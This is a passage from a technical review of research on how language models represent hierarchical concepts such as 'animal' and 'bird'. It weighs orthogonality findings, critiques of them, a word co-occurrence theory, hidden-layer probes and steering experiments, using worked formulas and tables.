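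The concepts may also differ between layers. In this theory, "animal" means that the next word names an animal. After "The corgi chased the", the next word is quite likely to be "ball", so the final hidden state may contain little of the animal vector even though the sentence is about a dog. A latent in a middle layer could still respond to the corgi. The method also doesn't cover names that take several tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Babe Ruth, who falls under "baseball player", and studies such cases in the intermediate layers.

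## Whether chance or word statistics explain the geometry

Park and colleagues derive their right angles from a requirement on category vectors. For example, adding the vector for "animal" must not affect the choice between birds and mammals. Two later groups explain the same angles without that requirement. Satvik Golechha and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that a whitened space with thousands of dimensions will show such angles for almost any word lists. Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart, in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), accept the geometry as real but attribute it to which words appear near each other in text. Nearly all the evidence on both sides comes from the output-layer vectors of Gemma-2B.

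### Opposites, nonsense and untrained vectors

Golechha and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' published code, with the same settings, on data that they thought should not show a hierarchical geometry. They first published the results in a shorter post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, where they only sketched the mathematical argument.

One dataset consists of emotion words from ChatGPT in six groups: joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Golechha and colleagues plotted the joy words in the plane spanned by the vector for "sadness" and the vector for all the emotions together. The joy words landed around zero on the sadness axis, and the plot looked much like the one for animals. Golechha and colleagues consider this a bad sign because they expected the joy words to have negative values, since joy and sadness are opposites.

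However, the theory under test predicts that words outside a category have a dot product of zero with the category's vector, so "mirth" should score the same on "sadness" as "invoice" does. Negative values for joy words would make sense if the vector were an axis from joy to sadness, but in this theory it represents membership in the sadness category.

Park replied on LessWrong that the critics had not estimated a joy vector, so their plot contained no information about one. Park estimated vectors for sadness and joy from the critics' word lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between them. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.02, so the two emotions are clearly similar, as siblings under "emotion" should be. The angle between sadness and "sadness minus joy" was about 47 degrees (cosine 0.68), so the opposites don't reproduce the right angle between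 a parent concept and its refinement.

The results from the nonsense categories are harder to dismiss. Golechha and colleagues made five groups of roughly a hundred unrelated words each, with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus" in one group. These groups gave the same kind of plot as the animals and also formed a simplex. They also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones, and the right angles and simplices appeared again.

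A commenter on the post wondered how the plots could have come out differently. The words for "mammal" are also used to estimate the "animal" vector, so they will score high on both vectors whatever they mean. The same holds for "random 1" and the union of all the random groups. The commenter also gathered from the code that the vertical axis is the mammal vector minus its component along the animal vector. If so, the plot's two axes are perpendicular by construction.

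The tight clusters at the corners of a simplex are probably also an artifact of the fit. A direction on which a hundred words all have the same projection must satisfy a hundred equations in 2,048 unknowns, so one almost always exists. Park and colleagues' estimator searches for directions of this kind. Their animal plots, like the critics' nonsense plots, show the same words that were used in the fit, so they are weaker evidence than clusters of held-out words would be.

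Park conceded in the reply that the original experiments had too few baselines and pointed to a revised paper that added the shuffled vectors and the test on separate samples of words. Park said the contribution on simplices was to define vectors with a length, from which the clustering follows, and acknowledged that the real tokens are somewhat scattered around the corners.

### How nested word lists produce a right angle

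The critics' proof assumes a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can then make all the token vectors orthogonal to one another, so Park and colleagues' orthogonality relations hold for any hierarchy, even a made-up one. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with six tokens, the letters a to f. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and the rest "rubes", and divide the bleggs into a "lant" (a), a "nant" (b) and a "blip" (c).

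Their example contains a slip. It represents "blegg" by the sum $a + b + c$. If each token vector has length one, the dot product of "blegg" with the refinement "lant minus blegg" is then $1 - 3 = -2$, when it should be zero. The relation between siblings survives, since "blegg" is orthogonal to "lant minus nant" either way. Replacing the sum with the average repairs the example:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(a+b+c)\cdot\left(a - \tfrac{1}{3}(a+b+c)\right) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.$$

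Park and colleagues' definition also requires the vector for "blegg" to be the average of its token vectors. The direction of "blegg" is $(a+b+c)/\sqrt{3}$, and each of its tokens has a projection of $1/\sqrt{3}$ on that direction. The vector with that direction and length is $(a+b+c)/3$, which is the average.

The same calculation covers most of the controls in this dispute. Suppose the parent's list has $n$ tokens and the child's has $k$, all with orthogonal vectors of length one, and that a fraction $q$ of the child's tokens also appear on the parent's list. Let $p$ and $c$ be the averages of the two lists. The lists share $qk$ tokens, so $c \cdot p = qk/(kn) = q/n$, while $p \cdot p = 1/n$. Hence

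$$(c - p)\cdot p = \frac{q-1}{n}, \qquad \cos(c-p,\,p) = \frac{q-1}{\sqrt{n/k + 1 - 2q}}.$$

For nested lists, $q = 1$ and the product is $1/n - 1/n = 0$, as in Park and colleagues' derivation for shuffled vectors, so random nested lists pass the test. If the lists share no tokens, $q = 0$ and the product is $-1/n$. For lists of equal length, the cosine is then about −0.71, so a randomly chosen "parent" fails, and neither result depends on what the tokens mean.

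Park's figure for the emotions fits this pattern. With the sign of the difference reversed, the cosine between sadness and "joy minus sadness" is −0.68, close to the −0.71 that two equally long lists of unrelated words would give. The critics' pair of opposites gives a result like that of a shuffled parent and child, as expected for two lists that don't overlap much.

(Whitening as Park and colleagues do it also subtracts the average of the vocabulary, so the six token vectors add up to zero and cannot all be orthogonal. This shifts $c \cdot p$ and $p \cdot p$ by the same amount, and the difference between them is still zero for nested lists.)

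Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues add that random vectors in $d$ dimensions are nearly orthogonal, because their cosines scatter around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For Gemma-2B that is about 0.02. They conclude that made-up hierarchies should satisfy the orthogonality relations up to errors of about this size.

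That conclusion is right for nested lists. Their conference poster's summary that whitening makes "almost everything almost orthogonal" is too broad, because it describes individual tokens and unrelated categories. A refinement, the child vector minus the parent vector, is orthogonal to the parent only if the child contains enough of the parent to offset the subtraction. Nested lists guarantee this overlap, which high dimension alone does not.

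### Controls that separate meaning from overlap

The table lists the controls on the parent-child angle. The last column gives the cosine that the formula predicts for tokens with nothing in common. For the 70% samples, this prediction assumes that the parent has two to three times as many words as the child.

| Categories and vectors | Overlap of the lists | Observed | From overlap alone |
|---|---|---|---|
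| Real child, random parent (Park and colleagues) | usually little or none | far below 0 | well below 0 |
| Real categories, shuffled vectors, all words (Park and colleagues) | child inside parent | near 0 | 0 |
| Nonsense categories, real vectors (Golechha and colleagues) | child inside parent | plots like those for animals | 0 |
| Real categories, untrained vectors (Golechha and colleagues) | child inside parent | plots like those for animals | 0 |
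| Real categories, shuffled vectors, separate samples of 70% (Park and colleagues) | about 70% of child in parent | about −0.2 | −0.24 to −0.19 |
| Real categories, real vectors, separate samples of 70% (Park and colleagues) | about 70% of child in parent | near 0 | −0.24 to −0.19 |

Only the last row departs from what the overlap predicts. Golechha and colleagues write that a convincing result must be clearly closer to zero than $1/\sqrt{d}$. That threshold suits nested lists but not separate samples, because chance gives zero only for nested lists.

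A small amount of similarity among the words of a category is enough to close that gap. Suppose that any two different animal words have a dot product of $\rho$ instead of zero. With plain averages, the cosine becomes

$$\cos(c-p,\,p) = \frac{(q-1)\sqrt{1-\rho}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}\,\sqrt{n/k+1-2q}}.$$

For a parent with 200 sampled words, a child with 100 and $q = 0.7$, the cosine is −0.24 at $\rho = 0$ and −0.05 at $\rho = 0.1$. Averaging over many words cancels the parts specific to each word and keeps the part they share, so the parent vector soon consists mostly of the shared part, which the child vector also contains.

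This calculation treats all animal words alike, so it doesn't require birds to resemble each other more than they resemble mammals. A "child" category of randomly chosen animals would also pass the test. The test with separate samples is therefore evidence that the parent is a real category in the model, but not that the child is.

The result for held-out words best survives the critique. Neither high dimension nor overlap can produce it, because a held-out word was not on the list used to compute the vector. None of the critics' three ablations uses held-out words. A nonsense category should fail a held-out test, because nothing about "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" would help identify another word on that list.

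Still, Park and colleagues compared the held-out birds with random words from the whole vocabulary, rather than with other animals. A "bird" vector that contained only the animal component would still distinguish birds from random words. The comparison therefore shows that the model's vectors group words by meaning, but not how many levels the grouping has. The similarity between sibling categories suggests more than one level. A sharper test would keep the same animal words and check whether their positions in the tree matter. Nava and Wyart ran such a test.

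Golechha and colleagues also object to whitening itself, because they think a transformation that makes opposites look orthogonal is a poor tool for studying models. The evidence favors whitening, at least for the output layer. When Muchane and colleagues trained their hierarchical sparse autoencoder on unwhitened unembedding vectors, they could see no coherent meaning in the latents.

### Words that appear together

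Nava and Wyart start from text rather than from the language model. They study word2vec, an older method that assigns each word a vector on the basis of the words around it. Earlier theoretical work showed that one can approximate these vectors directly from a table of co-occurrence statistics. The entry for words $i$ and $j$ is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)},$$

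where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two words appear near each other and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their overall frequencies. The entry is zero if the words appear together exactly as often as chance would have it, positive if they do so more often, and never larger than 2. Nava and Wyart computed the table from English Wikipedia, counting pairs up to 16 words apart and giving more weight to closer ones.

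Words that are close in WordNet turn out to have larger entries. If $d$ is the number of links between two words in the hierarchy, the average entry is roughly

$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}.$$

The average is 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for two siblings and 0.05 for concepts three links apart, so each additional link multiplies it by about 0.29. The decline remained when Nava and Wyart compared only pairs whose nearest shared ancestor lies at the same depth. They checked this because close pairs tend to share a more specific ancestor, which could have produced the decline by itself.

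These are averages, and individual pairs vary around them. The theory leaves out this variation by assuming that the entry depends only on distance. It predicts the vectors that such a table would produce for a perfect binary tree, in which every node above the bottom level has two children.

The calculation uses the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of weights, one for each word, that multiplication by the table only scales by a constant, the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of the word vectors, so contrasts with large eigenvalues place words far apart. A method limited to a few coordinates keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

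The theorem on the shape of the eigenvectors shows that each can be chosen to have one of two forms. The first gives the same weight to all words at the same depth, so it does not distinguish branches. The second contrasts the two branches below a single node, for instance plants with animals, and gives zero weight to every word outside them. This follows from the tree's symmetry, since swapping the two branches below a node changes no distance. A word outside those branches is equally far from matching words in each, so their opposite contributions to it cancel.

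The theorem on the order of the eigenvalues also requires similarity to be positive and to fall with distance. The largest eigenvalue then belongs to an eigenvector with the same sign everywhere. Among the contrasts, the leading eigenvalue for a taller subtree is at least as large as the one for a shorter subtree, so the contrast between plants and animals comes before the one between birds and fish, which comes before any contrast between two kinds of bird. Nava and Wyart call this a coarse-to-fine order and prove that it also holds for trees with any fixed number of children per node.

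### A tree of four words

Four words at the bottom of a tree are enough to see this happen. Let "flower" and "tree" fall under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" under "animal". Give each word a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its sibling and 0.25 with the two words on the other side:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

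The weights $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ have eigenvalue $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2$. The contrast between plants and animals, $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, has eigenvalue $1 + 0.5 - 0.25 - 0.25 = 1$. The contrasts between flower and tree, $(1, -1, 0, 0)$, and between bird and fish, $(0, 0, 1, -1)$, both have eigenvalue $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The eigenvalues therefore decrease from coarse to fine.

Scaling the eigenvectors as described gives each word four coordinates:

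$$\begin{aligned}
\text{flower} &= (0.71,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0), & \text{tree} &= (0.71,\ 0.5,\ -0.5,\ 0),\\
\text{bird} &= (0.71,\ -0.5,\ 0,\ 0.5), & \text{fish} &= (0.71,\ -0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5).
\end{aligned}$$

With only two coordinates, bird and fish would coincide, and so would flower and tree, but plants and animals would still be apart. (Whether the latents of a nested dictionary follow a similar order is a separate question.)

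The average of the two animal words is $(0.71, -0.5, 0, 0)$. Subtracting it from "bird" leaves $(0, 0, 0, 0.5)$, which is at right angles to the average. This is hierarchical orthogonality, and the example produces it using only a table in which similarity falls with distance, with no language model, no whitening and no requirement about what a category vector should do to the output.

The angle is exactly 90 degrees because the branches are the same size. If "animal" instead covers sparrow, eagle and trout, with a similarity of 0.5 between the two birds and 0.25 between either bird and the trout, the cosine between "animal" and "bird minus animal" is 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. There are more birds than fish, so the "animal" average is closer to the birds. WordNet's branches differ greatly in size, so a theory of this kind predicts angles close to 90 degrees rather than exactly 90.

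The example also exaggerates the gaps between levels. The curve that Nava and Wyart fitted to Wikipedia gives a similarity of 0.17 between siblings and 1.97 between a word and itself. With similarities from this curve, the four eigenvalues are about 2.16, 2.11, 1.80 and 1.80. The order is the same, but the eigenvalue for the coarse contrast is only about 17% larger than those for the fine ones. Larger trees behave somewhat differently because a coarse contrast covers more words. Even so, noise in real data could easily mix levels this close together.

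### Trees of fifteen words

Before testing the theory, Nava and Wyart cleaned up the hierarchy considerably. They kept only nouns that are single tokens in Gemma, which left 17,566 words. To handle ambiguous words, they matched each WordNet sense with the word that most clearly belongs to it and dropped senses without a clear match, which left 11,735 sense-word pairs. Where a concept had several parents, they kept only the one that placed it deepest below the root. Finally, they removed concepts without a suitable word and joined each remaining concept to its nearest surviving ancestor.

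The tests therefore cover only the most tree-like part of the vocabulary, after the researchers have made it into a tree. They can show that the geometry follows a tree where a tree is a fair description, but they provide no evidence about concepts with two parents or about ambiguous words. Nava and Wyart acknowledge the gap for ambiguous words.

They sampled perfect binary subtrees from this hierarchy, each three levels deep with 15 words, taking up to 5,000 per root word. Only 21 root words had such a subtree. For each subtree, they compared the similarities that the fitted curve predicts with the actual dot products between the word vectors, using both word2vec-style vectors from Wikipedia and Gemma-2B's whitened unembedding vectors.

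Comparing eigenvectors one by one would not work. In the four-word tree, the two fine contrasts share the eigenvalue 0.5, so any mixture of them is an equally good eigenvector, and a little noise decides which mixture appears. Nava and Wyart instead compared the spaces spanned by the first $k$ eigenvectors:

$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\left\|U_k^\top V_k\right\|_F^2.$$

The columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the first $k$ eigenvectors of the observed and predicted tables, respectively, and the double bars with an F denote the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets of columns span the same space and averages $k/15$ if one of the spaces is random. It is always 1 at $k = 15$, because both spaces then cover all 15 dimensions, so only smaller values of $k$ are informative.

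Both kinds of vector matched the prediction much better than vectors shuffled across the whole vocabulary did. In an example tree of organisms, Gemma's leading eigenvector had roughly constant weights, the second separated plants from animals, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees, as the theory predicts.

Shuffling across the vocabulary is a lenient control because it replaces 15 related words with 15 unrelated ones. An appendix adds a stricter control that keeps the same 15 vectors and only permutes their positions in the tree. If a group of animal words all resembled each other equally, their real arrangement would do no better than this control. The real arrangement did better for both word2vec and Gemma, which is evidence of levels below the top that was missing from the held-out words. Using smaller trees of seven words raised the number of usable roots from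 21 to 144, and agreement exceeded the stricter control for most of them, but not all.

The choice of coordinates could have mattered here, because whitening removes differences in variance between directions, and a coarse-to-fine order ranks directions by variance. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* suggests how large the effect could be, though in image models rather than language models.

 

According to *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026), the 95 leading directions of CLIP, a model that embeds images, are among those that together carry about two thirds of the squared length of its vectors before whitening. After whitening, these 95 carry 12%, exactly their share of the 768 dimensions. The order Nava and Wyart found survives whitening because they whitened with the statistics of the whole vocabulary and then looked at 15 words, whose vectors can still vary more in some directions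 than in others. They also repeated the test on Gemma's vectors, centered but not whitened, and the agreement again exceeded both controls. This second test is more relevant to nested dictionaries, which are trained in the model's ordinary coordinates.

### The parent-child angle without a language model

Nava and Wyart then ran Park and colleagues' test, with the same estimator and separate 70% samples, on Gemma's unembedding vectors and on vectors they built from the fitted curve. In both cases, the cosines between parents and their children's refinements clustered near zero. In an appendix, the built vectors also passed a version of the test on held-out words, although their results varied more than Gemma's.

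The main comparison in this experiment is with randomly chosen parents, which fail for the arithmetical reason given above, so the contrast adds little. It matters more that Nava and Wyart built the vectors from their cleaned-up WordNet tree rather than from Wikipedia's co-occurrence table. They computed the distance between each pair of words in the tree and converted it into a similarity with the exponential curve. The tree is therefore built into the vectors, and the experiment shows that any set of vectors whose similarity falls with tree distance in this way will pass Park and colleagues' test. Wikipedia bears on the result through the curve and through the separate finding that word2vec vectors from real text follow the predicted order.

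Together, these results support the claim that the geometry needs no mechanism specific to hierarchy. Word2vec arranges the words from coarse to fine, even though it has no layers that could reason about categories and its training does not explicitly require it to represent "animal" separately from the distinction between birds and mammals. Finding the same arrangement in Gemma's output layer therefore does not show that Gemma has learned a special way of handling "is a kind of" relations.

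Nava and Wyart go further in their conclusion, writing that the organization may be useful for function "but is not driven by it". Their evidence doesn't establish this. They show that word statistics are sufficient for the geometry and that Gemma's vectors resemble what those statistics would produce, but not that Gemma acquired its geometry this way. They describe extending their theory to the training of transformers, the type of network behind Gemma, as an open challenge. A direct test would be to train language models on altered text in which related words no longer appear together, and check whether the right angles disappear.

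Even if the geometry comes from word statistics, it can still affect the model's output. Adding the animal vector makes animal words more likely, wherever the vector came from. Park and colleagues' account of what such vectors do and Nava and Wyart's account of how they could arise can therefore both be true of the same model.

The origin of the geometry does not affect how a nested dictionary is trained, but it does affect how the result should be interpreted. If "animal" comes before "bird" in a trained dictionary, the order may exist only because animal words appear in similar contexts and the model has learned that pattern from text.

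## Evidence from hidden layers

Researchers train nested dictionaries on hidden activations, such as the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The geometry Park and colleagues describe, and the dispute over it, concern unembedding vectors, which serve a different function in the model. A hierarchy could be present at the output layer and absent from the hidden layers, or the reverse.

### What context does to a concept

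A token has the same unembedding vector in every text, so "bat" has one vector for both the animal and the sports equipment. The hidden vector at that word depends on the text before it, so the vectors for the two senses can lie far apart in a middle layer. This might make a hierarchy of hidden vectors cleaner than one of unembedding vectors.

Context also changes the hidden states of words whose meaning is clear. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about 1,000 words in short template sentences and ran them through 23 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. One template was neutral ("Thinking of the following concept"), and the others directed attention to the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, feelings or general knowledge. For each word, they subtracted the hidden state in the neutral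 sentence from the state in another sentence, at a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth.

A context shifts the vectors of different words differently, and the strongest single direction explains only 7 to 15% of the variance in these shifts. The shifts are not random, though, since the spread that Hu and colleagues report corresponds to a typical angle of about 38 to 50 degrees from the average shift, compared with 90 degrees for random directions. A fixed category vector is therefore a usable approximation in a hidden layer. But a refinement such as "bird" minus "animal" probably changes somewhat with the context, because the subtraction cancels only the part of the shift that both words share. The study did not compare parent and child concepts, so the size of this change is unknown for such pairs.

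Park and colleagues define a category vector by its effect on the next token, but a hidden vector also affects the prediction of later words. Their definition would exclude an "animal" direction that matters only several words later.

### From a city to its country

Researchers usually look for such directions with a linear probe. A probe for "animal" computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and predicts that the concept is present if the sum is high enough. Researchers keep probes linear because a more flexible predictor could compute the answer from information that the model stores in some other form. Still, an activation vector has thousands of numbers, and even a linear probe may find a pattern in them that no later layer uses.

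In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues derived their directions from the model's own computation. They studied two Llama models from Meta (3B and 8B) and two Qwen3 models from Alibaba (8B and 14B), using hierarchies of locations, persons, organizations, organisms and research topics. Every entry has exactly one parent. The location hierarchy uses "is part of" rather than "is a kind of", so Osaka is part of Japan, which is part of Eastern Asia, which is part of Asia.

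For Llama 3.1 8B, they take the hidden state $\mathbf{s}$ at the last token of "Osaka" in layer 12 and the hidden state $\mathbf{o}$ of "Japan" in layer 21. They then approximate the way the second depends on the first by a linear map,

$$\mathbf{o} \approx \mathbf{W}\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b},$$

where $\mathbf{W}$ is an average of the model's derivatives over eight training examples. Running the map backwards, with only its 160 strongest directions, sends "Japan" back to layer 12:

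$$\tilde{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{Japan}} = \text{average of } \mathbf{W}^{\dagger}(\mathbf{o} - \mathbf{b}).$$

This vector, scaled to length one, is the direction for "part of Japan". A place is assigned to whichever candidate parent has the largest dot product with the place's hidden state. Each domain and depth has its own map, so the step from city to country uses a different map from the step from country to region.

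The test is fairly demanding because whole branches are missing from training. The location maps were trained on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested on places in Asia and Africa. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 0.68 for locations, 0.52 for research topics, 0.89 for persons, 0.93 for organizations and 0.72 for organisms. Using the average hidden state of a parent's children as the parent's direction gave accuracies between 0.29 and 0.47. These figures cover only relations that the model got right in a multiple-choice question, and chance accuracy differs between levels, so the domains are hard to compare.

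A linear map from "Osaka" to "Japan" would be weak evidence for a nested dictionary by itself, since such a map can connect directions that have nothing in common. Sakata and colleagues test something closer to what a dictionary requires by mapping the parent's vector back to the child's layer and comparing the two there. The hidden state for Osaka has a larger component along "part of Japan" than along the other candidates. This ranking does not test whether a latent could fire on Japanese places and stay near zero on all others, as a latent for Japan would have to.

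The predictions at different levels can also contradict each other. The method placed the Chinese city of Leping in India, but correctly gave Eastern Asia and Asia as the next two levels. For "dolphin", it correctly gave Cetacea, the order of whales and dolphins, but then classified Cetacea as fish. Because the method predicts each level separately, the results do not show that a concept's vector contains the vectors of both its parent and its grandparent.

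### Distances in WordNet

A structural probe looks for the whole tree at once. Researchers first used it for grammar, and *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) gives the standard form: a linear map into a smaller space in which the squared distance between two words approximates the number of links between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, replaced the grammatical tree with WordNet's nouns. They fitted a matrix $B$ so that

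$$\left\| (\mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j)B \right\|_2^2 \approx d_{ij},$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ and $\mathbf{h}_j$ are hidden activations for two nouns and $d_{ij}$ is the number of WordNet links between them.

The squared distance connects this probe to hierarchical orthogonality. If "animal" is at $(0, 0)$, "bird" at $(1, 0)$ and "sparrow" at $(1, 1)$, the squared distances are 1 from animal to bird, 1 from bird to sparrow and 2 from animal to sparrow. These match the number of links between the concepts because the two steps are at right angles. A perfect score would therefore mean that successive refinements are orthogonal, but only in the coordinates learned by the probe. A dictionary works in the model's original coordinates, where the same refinements may not be orthogonal.

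The scores were well short of perfect. With 200-dimensional probes, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances on test nouns peaked at 0.29 for Pythia-1.4B, a small model with public checkpoints from throughout training, and at 0.41 for Meta's Llama2-13B. Similar probes for grammar reached 0.81 and 0.82. Scores were highest in the middle layers, where researchers often train sparse dictionaries, and lower at both ends.

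The distance probe may fall short partly because it has to predict exact distances in the tree. Orhan and colleagues doubt that a model needs to represent the distance from "dog" to "river" as precisely as the distance from "dog" to "cat", and most pairs in a large tree are far apart, like "dog" and "river". An alternative probe, designed to recover which concepts are near each other rather than their exact distances, did better on measures of the tree's shape. In two dimensions, the distance probe placed the larger groups of mammals well but missed the individual links.

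Part of the score may also reflect the form of words rather than their meaning. For example, "dog" and "hunting dog" are close in WordNet and share a word. Speech models trained on music or environmental sounds, with very little speech in their training data, scored about as well on WordNet distances as models trained on English speech, so most of the speech models' score seems to reflect how the words sound. Shared tokens could raise text models' scores in the same way, but they are available from the first layer on, so they probably don't fully explain the rise toward the middle layers.

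### When the levels appear

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained probes for 35 WordNet categories on the output layer of Pythia-160M, using its unembedding vectors. All 35 became decodable within the first 1,000 of the model's 143,000 training steps, and the median accuracy rose from 0.499 at the start of training to 0.874 at the end. Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the train-test split lowered the final median only to 0.841. Park and colleagues do not describe taking this precaution with their held-out words. The small drop makes it less likely that pairs such as "dog" and "dogs" explain their result, although they used a different model and test.

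The evidence is less clear on whether broad categories form before narrow ones. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that they do, for a simplified version of the TinyStories texts. Its broad categories include parts of speech, such as verbs. Orhan and colleagues tested only nouns from WordNet and saw no such sequence among semantic categories. Both findings can be right, because a model can learn to tell verbs from nouns early in training without learning "animal" before "bird".

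Researchers studying finished models cannot control what the models were trained on. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, therefore invented a hierarchy and added it to the training text. The hierarchy is a binary tree with three levels of branching and eight made-up creatures or things at its ends. Each of the seven branching points has two made-up properties, which everything below it shares. Each added sentence looks ordinary and states one of these properties, and none names a category. The researchers mixed these sentences into the original training data of partly trained Pythia models and of OLMo 2, another open model family, for 5,000 steps. The sentences made up about 2 to 4% of the tokens.

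After the extra training, the researchers clustered the hidden states of the eight names, taken from layer 8 of 12 in Pythia-160M and layer 8 of 16 in OLMo 2 1B. The clusters matched the invented tree exactly in OLMo and almost exactly in Pythia. Neither model had shown this tree before, so neither the clustering method nor the spelling of the names can explain it. A tree of eight names is much simpler than the vocabulary of English, but this is the cleanest evidence that a transformer's middle layers can learn a hierarchy with several levels from next-token prediction alone.

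The models' predictions also followed the tree. After training on sentences in which a "bisder" "chubbles bragely", a model assigned a higher probability to the bisder's sibling in the tree, a "ruper", doing the same than to the ruper having a property taught for something in another category. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text.

The result fits Nava and Wyart's view that hierarchical geometry comes from the statistics of text. They count how often related words appear near each other, but in the invented data, each training sequence on the tree covers all eight names in random order, so siblings are no closer to each other in the text than other pairs of names are. Siblings instead share the properties that appear beside them.

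Unexpectedly, larger models favored siblings less than smaller ones did with the same amount of invented text, across Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and from OLMo 2 1B to 7B. This may be because larger models memorize the separate facts sooner, which the researchers tested and confirmed only for Pythia. In contrast, Orhan and colleagues found that larger Pythia models scored higher on WordNet distances. The two results rely on different measures and different amounts of text, but together they are a good reason not to assume that a hierarchy found in a small model will be stronger, or weaker, in a large one.

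### Changing a parent inside the model

This evidence does not yet show that a model uses the levels of its hierarchy. Sobotka and colleagues found a tree in the hidden states and tree-like behavior in the same models, but the shared properties in the text could have produced each separately. To find out whether a model uses the levels, researchers would need to edit the hidden state and observe what changes.

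Sakata and colleagues did this for parents. To move a child from parent $c$ to parent $c'$, they changed the hidden state at the last token of the child's name in every layer:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \beta \|\mathbf{h}\|_2\,(\mathbf{v}_{c'} - \mathbf{v}_c).$$

The edit succeeds if the model then assigns the new parent a higher probability than the old one. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits changed the country of the Indian town of Silvassa to Japan and the sport of the baseball player Hank Aaron to soccer, but failed to change LeBron James's sport from basketball to tennis. The table compares the success rate of these edits with the accuracy of reading out the parent, on examples that all four models answered correctly.

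| Model | Persons: parent read out | Persons: edit succeeds | Organisms: parent read out | Organisms: edit succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

In Qwen3 14B, the directions identify an organism's parent category 80% of the time, but shifting the hidden activations along them changes the model's answer in only 12% of cases. The four models have similar accuracy but differ in how often this intervention changes their answers.

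The low figures may partly reflect the multiple-choice format of the prompts. With plain sentences of the form "X is a Y", the success rate for organisms in Qwen3 14B rose from 0.12 to 0.47. With the same prompts, the simple average of the children's hidden states did slightly better, at 0.54. So a failed edit does not prove that the model lacks a usable parent direction. A hard enough push can also change an answer through a direction that the model normally ignores, which limits what a successful edit can show.

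These edits also don't test whether the parts of a concept can be changed independently, as a nested dictionary assumes. If "sparrow" is the sum of an animal part, a bird part and a remainder, one should be able to replace any part and keep the others. Pushing "sparrow" from animal toward plant should not change the odds of bird against mammal, and replacing the bird part with a mammal part should preserve everything that holds for animals in general. Sakata and colleagues test the edited model only for the new parent. They do not report whether the model still treats Silvassa as a town after the edit places it in Japan, or whether its region changes from Southern to Eastern Asia. Chanin and colleagues did edit a parent inside a child when they removed "starts with S" from the latent for "short", but that is a fact about spelling, so these experiments don't settle whether parent and child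 parts can each be changed without affecting the other for categories such as animal and bird.

A steering study of other concepts gives some idea of what to expect. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions from pairs of opposites, such as beautiful and ugly or soft and hard, in layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. They added one direction to the hidden state of a word and asked the model to rate the word on the other scales. Steering "piano" toward "beautiful" also tended to make the model rate it as softer, and across pairs of scales, the size of this side effect tracked the cosine between the two directions. Both the side effects and the effect on the intended scale were much smaller in the 70B model.

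Neither "beautiful" nor "hard" falls under the other, and a thing can surely be both. Park and colleagues would expect such concepts to be at right angles in suitable coordinates, but they are not at right angles in the ordinary coordinates of the middle layers. Three components explain over 45% of the variance among the 32 directions in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger, whereas they would explain about 9% if the directions were all orthogonal. If the same rule holds for parent and child concepts, whether a push toward "animal" disturbs the choice between bird and mammal will depend on an angle in the layer being edited, and right angles at the output layer do not determine that angle.

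### Many domains and one list

A nested dictionary has a single list of latents for everything the model represents, so it matters whether the hierarchies of places and animals have anything in common. Sakata and colleagues trained their maps on one domain and tested them on another. Accuracy stayed fairly high for many pairs of domains, but the edits worked far less often, and for some pairs they almost never did. Within a domain, scores peaked when the maps used roughly 150 to 250 dimensions, out of 3,072 to 5,120 in the hidden states. The maps' directions overlapped less between domains than within them.

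The edits deserve more weight here than the accuracy. The direction for "part of Japan" starts from the model's vector for "Japan", which presumably resembles the vector for "Osaka". A map from the wrong domain could preserve enough of that resemblance to pick the right country without capturing anything general about hierarchies. A baseline without the map would show how much of the accuracy comes from the resemblance.

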